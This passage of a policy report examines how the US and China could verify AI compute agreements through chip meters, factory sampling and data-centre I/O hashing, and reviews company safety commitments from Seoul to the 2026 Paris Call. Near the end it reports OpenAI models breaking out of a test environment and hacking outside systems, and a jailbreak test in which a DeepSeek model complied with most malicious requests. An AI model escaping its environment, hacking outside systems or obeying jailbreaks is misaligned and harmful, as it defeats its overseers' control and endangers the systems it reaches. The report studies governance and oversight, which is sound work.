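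If the two sides can't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. The two processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps two nested enclosures, one built by each side.

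A sound design is no help if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie would put inspectors in the factories and have them take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If only 100 chips are altered, the chance of detection falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a plan to train a large model on altered chips than a plan that needs only a few of them.

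Joint design addresses the H20 complaint fairly well. Similarly, in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each superpower could measure the other's explosion with its own instruments. But joint design is slow, and it requires American and Chinese security engineers to work together on chips while the United States tries to keep the best ones away from China. American officials might also worry that Chinese engineers would learn how to attack the devices as well as how to build them.

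### When each side makes its own chips

An agreement today could rely on a chip supply chain that runs mostly through Taiwan and a few allied countries. If China equips its data centres with Huawei chips, inspectors will also have to count production at SMIC, and the United States will no longer be able to have Nvidia add a feature to the chips China uses. China would have less reason to fear American backdoors, but the United States would have to trust meters inside Chinese chips.

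Re-running a job to check it also becomes harder when the chips differ. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation because they round numbers and add them in different orders. Over a long run, these differences can add up to produce a different model. An inspector who repeated a Huawei job on Nvidia chips could therefore mistake an accurate record for a false one. A neutral test site would need both kinds of chip, or software that imitates each of them exactly.

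*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes checking the data that enters and leaves a data centre instead of checking the chips. A device placed where the data centre connects to the outside world would make a hash of all this data. Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any computing, would let each side watch what the other's equipment sends. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. They could later pick some at random and ask the operator to show, at a secure site, that the matching data came from declared work. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

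The device would work with any make of chip, and neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built. So far it exists only as a design and a simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data centre link carries 100,000, but other equipment already does similar work at full speed. The device is meant to stop a cheat from getting the results of secret work out of the building, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the building had no other connection, and comparing results across different chips would remain a problem.

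According to the taxonomy, chipmaking will stay concentrated until roughly 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. If on-chip tools take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, a programme that began in 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. These dates are rough guesses, but they point to a conflict within American policy. Control over chip supply could help Washington get verification tools installed, but withholding chips gives China a reason to end that control.

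### Treaty bodies

Belfield proposes four institutions that would use such tools. One is domestic regulation, in which each government would require risk assessments before the largest training runs, stronger security, reports on how data centres use their chips and independent tests before release. This option needs the least new technology. Its main weakness is that countries can't tell whether a rival's regulator is honest, especially when that regulator also wants its own country's companies to win.

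An International AI Agency would make these national systems more consistent. It would begin by testing models and agreeing on safeguards, and only later try out audits and inspections of data centres. But like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it could inspect only countries that let it in. The nuclear system also took decades to build, and Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes might too, which could be far too late at the current pace of AI development.

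Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would give access to the best chips to countries that follow the agency's rules. It would start with a registry, add random audits and later require features on the chips themselves. The incentive would no longer work on China once it could make enough good chips at home, an objection that is more serious for the 2030s than for today.

Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint public-private project. Belfield argues that this would be safer and less adversarial than leaving them to companies or single states. Beijing would be more likely to see the project as an alliance pooling its chips to win.

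In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above an agreed size, measured in FLOP. Hardware would enforce the limit, a worldwide registry would track chips and their users, and governments would control production and exports. They compare the system to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors check afterwards. A panel of experts would lower the limit as better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous.

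The pause button could prevent a forbidden run, whereas inspections may discover it too late. But whoever controlled the button could also cripple another country's economy, and few governments would give a rival that power. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse, but it would also let a violator's allies block the response. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their three kinds of measure to the legs of a tripod, all of which are needed, but according to the taxonomy's ratings, the hardware measures do not yet exist.

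### From the laboratory to an agreement

A successful experiment shows that a tool can work with a cooperative operator and a small number of chips. Tee and Happel rented their H200s from a cloud company that had no reason to deceive them. Only long testing by experts trying to defeat the method could show whether it would work against a state that owned the chips and wanted to cheat.

Imperfect tools can still be useful, since in Gan's model even a one-in-three chance of catching a breach in time can deter it. But governments have to agree to install them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their assessment, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists.

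Governments with enough political will could also use cruder tools. They could gather their declared chips in a few places, cut the power and let inspectors confirm that the machines stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks fail. It requires no new chip, but hidden clusters would remain a problem and the idle machines would be enormously expensive. Meters, logs and network devices would let most of those machines keep running under inspection, which would make an agreement cheaper and so easier to accept. Inspectors would still have to enter the buildings, and neither the United States nor China appears to have offered to admit the other's inspectors.

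## Company commitments as a complement to state controls

Neither the United States nor China has offered to admit the other's inspectors, but companies in both countries have promised to test their own models for dangerous abilities. Such promises are a form of industry self-governance, in which companies adopt safety rules, individually or together, that the law doesn't require. They need no treaty and can cover things that chip rules cannot. So far, outsiders have checked very few of these promises.

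### What compute rules leave out

A training-compute threshold identifies a developer that may have built a dangerous model, but someone must test the model to find out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how leading developers plan to do this. They test during training, before release and afterwards, and try to draw out everything the model can do, because a less thorough test would miss abilities that a determined user could find. Their policies call for halting development or release if their safeguards are too weak for the abilities the tests reveal.

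Such tests can catch changes that a count of training compute misses. For example, a developer may make an old model much more dangerous by giving it new tools, without using any more training compute.

Company rules also cover the security of a model's weights. A model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a thief could carry it out on a portable drive. The thief would gain the product of months of training on thousands of chips without buying any. Now that BIS has repealed its export classification for weights, protecting them is mostly the companies' job.

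A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse after release, close accounts and withdraw the model. Export controls do none of this. But a developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these powers, and many of the leading Chinese developers publish theirs.

Companies can sign the same text when their governments can't agree on one. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. A week later, a Chinese company signed the same safety commitments as Google and OpenAI.

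### Seoul and the Chinese pledge

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, which secured the commitments together with South Korea, the signers agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists three outcomes the companies are expected to achieve, which broadly concern risk management, accountability and transparency. Each company decides for itself what level of risk is intolerable, so two signers can both comply while applying very different standards.

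The Chinese signer was Zhipu, a start-up. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic (MLex, 2025). Three of the 20 signatories were then Chinese. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows no later additions.

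BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, between the summit and those additions, saying that the company's research advanced China's military modernisation. BIS may have been right, but it made no allowance for Zhipu's safety promises. An American signatory would now take a legal risk by comparing test methods with Zhipu in much technical detail. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only a few weeks after the listing, so it did not deter every Chinese company. But any company considering the commitments could see that signing them would not protect it from US export controls.

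In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a pledge of their own. Singer finds that it closely resembles the Seoul text and sometimes uses identical wording. The signers of both promised to red-team for severe threats, to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to organise internally for safety. The Chinese pledge has more on securing data and infrastructure, and includes a line on open-source models. The Seoul text puts much more emphasis on red lines and on what a company will do if a model reaches one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was encouraging AI.

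The Chinese pledge also has state backing. A think tank under the industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. The alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company may therefore read the pledge as advance notice of a regulation. For foreign governments, the pledge is also a better guide to what Beijing might accept than an American company's promise is to what Washington might accept.

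### The American bodies and the Paris Call

Four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and two more, Amazon and Meta, joined later. The forum supports research on safety testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. This information is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often one member has warned the others.

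The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also purely American. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was its chief architect and that the idea came from a conversation at the state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before the signing. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

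The tech firms that signed the accord promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord fits on one page and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

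The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published one. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models. If the company writes the standards itself, the auditor may be able to confirm only that the company follows them.

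Governments and companies signed the Paris Call together on 9 November 2026, but the lists of signers differ. The Canadian prime minister's office named six states and ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese start-up Sakana AI. The call remained open to new signers, which could explain the extra states but not the missing company.

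Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). No Chinese company signed.

The developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use". That would cover unreleased models, and it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act does. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives a reluctant company plenty of room to decline. All the signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The wording on serious incidents is looser. The signers agreed in general terms to share information and early warnings, but on the details they only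 recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

| | Main promises | Chinese companies | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks the company cannot reduce | Zhipu, later MiniMax and 01.AI | The published frameworks |
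| Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Red-teaming, openness about models, data security | 17 at first | Some signers' models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Share warnings about threats and vulnerabilities | None | Nothing in public |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Safety team, technical controls, auditor, board committee | None | Nothing yet; first deadline 31 December |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shutdown mechanisms, outside evaluation, shared results | None | Nothing yet |

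### What the checks found

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The scores measure written commitments, so they don't show how carefully a developer tests its models or whether it follows its framework.

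None of the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments was among the twelve. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American advocacy group, compared developers in November 2025 and found that three had no public safety framework. All the American companies in the comparison had published one, so the three were Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Zhipu had promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise.

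A missing document doesn't prove that a company skips its tests, but the models themselves also provide some evidence. Singer mentions an early DeepSeek model whose safeguards users could easily bypass with prompts, and which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several models with a common jailbreaking method. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. A gap that wide is hard to attribute to bias, although CAISI is part of a rival government and had a strong motive to publicise a bad result. The result came nine months after DeepSeek signed a pledge to red-team its models.

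Anthropic, an American company, used to commit in its safety policy to pausing development of any model it could not make safe enough, whatever its competitors did. It removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It instead offered regular public reports on the risks of its models and recommendations for the whole industry.

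The argument is serious, and the formal models of races support it, but it would also justify dropping any safety rule that slows a company down. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company most, and that is also when a competitor is most likely to be pressing ahead. Anthropic in effect accepted the long-standing criticism of self-governance that a company can't be expected to keep a promise alone when doing so hurts its business.

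The risk reports have given outsiders more to examine. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

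METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A Chinese official trying to judge the safety of American models has only the public evidence, and an American official studying a Chinese model usually has even less.

OpenAI already had a published framework when its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

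### Speed, expertise and the pull of competition

Self-governance is fast. The White House accord was signed about a week after the dinner conversation that led to it, while the EU has failed for well over a year to update one number. Developers also know their models better than any regulator does. A company can change its tests as soon as someone discovers a new way to misuse a model, without a legislature's permission.

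The accord was reached quickly, partly because it required little of its signers. None had to delay a model, and several already had safety teams.

A better argument for company commitments is that lawmakers can build on them. California can fine a large developer that breaks the safety framework SB 53 requires it to publish. The law uses a compute threshold to identify companies and relies on their frameworks for detail that legislators could not have written themselves. This makes the commitments somewhat enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to write frameworks too vague to violate.

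Competition pushes companies to be less cautious. In September 2026, according to Basu, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI said it would delay its own share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately. Executives may sincerely want to be careful, but every month of delay now costs them a lot of money. Nvidia, which signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, long denied that its chips were being smuggled to China, which shows how poorly a company may judge conduct that earns it revenue.

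Companies also use the rivalry with China to argue against binding rules. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government in 2025 about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". He thinks such arguments are mistaken, because good rules often speed up development by making clear what a company is liable for. If he is right, companies give up less by being careful than they believe, but they still act on that belief.

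A larger American lead in chips would ease this pressure only where it comes from Chinese companies. Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, and export controls don't slow them because they can buy as many Nvidia chips as they can afford. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it would have had reason to worry about these American competitors even if China had had no chips.

### Slowing down together

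If no company can realistically slow down alone, companies could try to do it together. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh, who recount this, add that over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing.

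These statements are good evidence that the executives would prefer a slower race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can stay stuck in a race that neither wants, and the executives seem to think they are in that position. But their statements don't commit them to slowing down, and the accord that Amodei and Musk had signed by the end of the month places no limit on speed. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors, and a pause that kept companies in their current positions would certainly suit the leaders.

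Antitrust law gives American companies a reason to go to the government before agreeing limits with each other. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to release no model more capable than their current ones for six months, customers could argue that this was such an agreement. Safety would be a weak defence, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in 1978. A society of professional engineers had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court refused to treat competition itself as a harm.

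Companies can still do a lot within these limits. Sharing a test method or a warning about a vulnerability carries little antitrust risk because it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. Discussing release dates is much riskier. Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance how it views a planned agreement. Congress could also exempt an agreement to slow down. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision.

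No court has ruled on whether AI companies can agree to a safety pause under antitrust law. A court might be more likely to allow an agreement triggered by a measured danger than a flat ban on new models. Antitrust is also a convenient excuse for inaction, since any of these companies could slow down on its own without breaking the law.

An agreement that included Chinese companies would be even harder. It could fall under the competition laws of both countries, and technical exchanges with a company on the Entity List might need an American licence. The leaders whom Fudenberg and Koh name all run American companies, and a pause that bound only those companies would shorten their lead over China, which would be Washington's first objection. Beijing has shown no interest in removing that objection and has already dismissed one of the AI industry's proposals to slow down as fearmongering.

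### Voluntary, with a licence in the background

Company promises became harder to distinguish from legal duties in 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days.

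The order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. No law requires a company to submit its models for testing, but every company now knows that the government can use export controls against one that displeases it.

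Government pressure solves part of the problem with company promises. A company that delays a release at officials' request needn't worry as much about its American competitors, because the same officials can press them too. It also hasn't made an agreement with those competitors that antitrust law might forbid. The government could in principle slow all frontier AI development in the United States this way.

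But the testing framework is secret. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it, objecting to a "confidential process" that gives the government priority access to frontier models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which tests a model must pass or whether the government treats all developers alike.

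Secrecy also makes the framework nearly useless for cooperation with China, because Beijing can't match a standard it hasn't seen. Beijing may also suspect that American agencies want early access to a model so that they can use its hacking abilities before anyone else learns about them. And because Washington forced the withdrawal through export controls, which it also uses to hold back Chinese companies, a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether any new rule is meant to restrain dangerous American models or Chinese companies.

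### What governments can take from company rules

Company rules can't replace an agreement between states. Google can't inspect Alibaba's data centres, and neither company can stop the other from rewriting its policy. The record of American companies suggests that they drop their most burdensome promises first. For the United States and China to rely on a limit on training, both governments would have to impose it on all their companies at once and check each other's compliance.

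Company commitments are much more useful as preparation for agreements between governments. The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge already share much of their language on red-teaming and transparency, so officials who wanted a common testing standard would have a text to start from. Companies also hold most of the information that governments would need to exchange. Washington can use its new incident channel to warn Beijing about an American model only if the company that built the model has told Washington about the problem, and Beijing depends on Chinese companies in the same way.

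Even this preparation depends on the two governments. Chinese companies rarely commit to anything the state opposes, and American companies can discuss little of substance with a blacklisted Chinese company. Singer hoped in January 2025 that companies on both sides would provide "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. Since then two more Chinese companies have joined the Seoul commitments, and none has signed the Paris Call.

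Incident reports would be a sensible place to resume, because sharing them slows nobody down and reveals less than a joint test would. If American and Chinese companies described incidents to their own governments in the same format, officials could compare the reports directly when they used the channel. Each government would only have to trust the other's companies to describe what had gone wrong. BIS could help by stating publicly that companies may send these descriptions to blacklisted counterparts without a licence.
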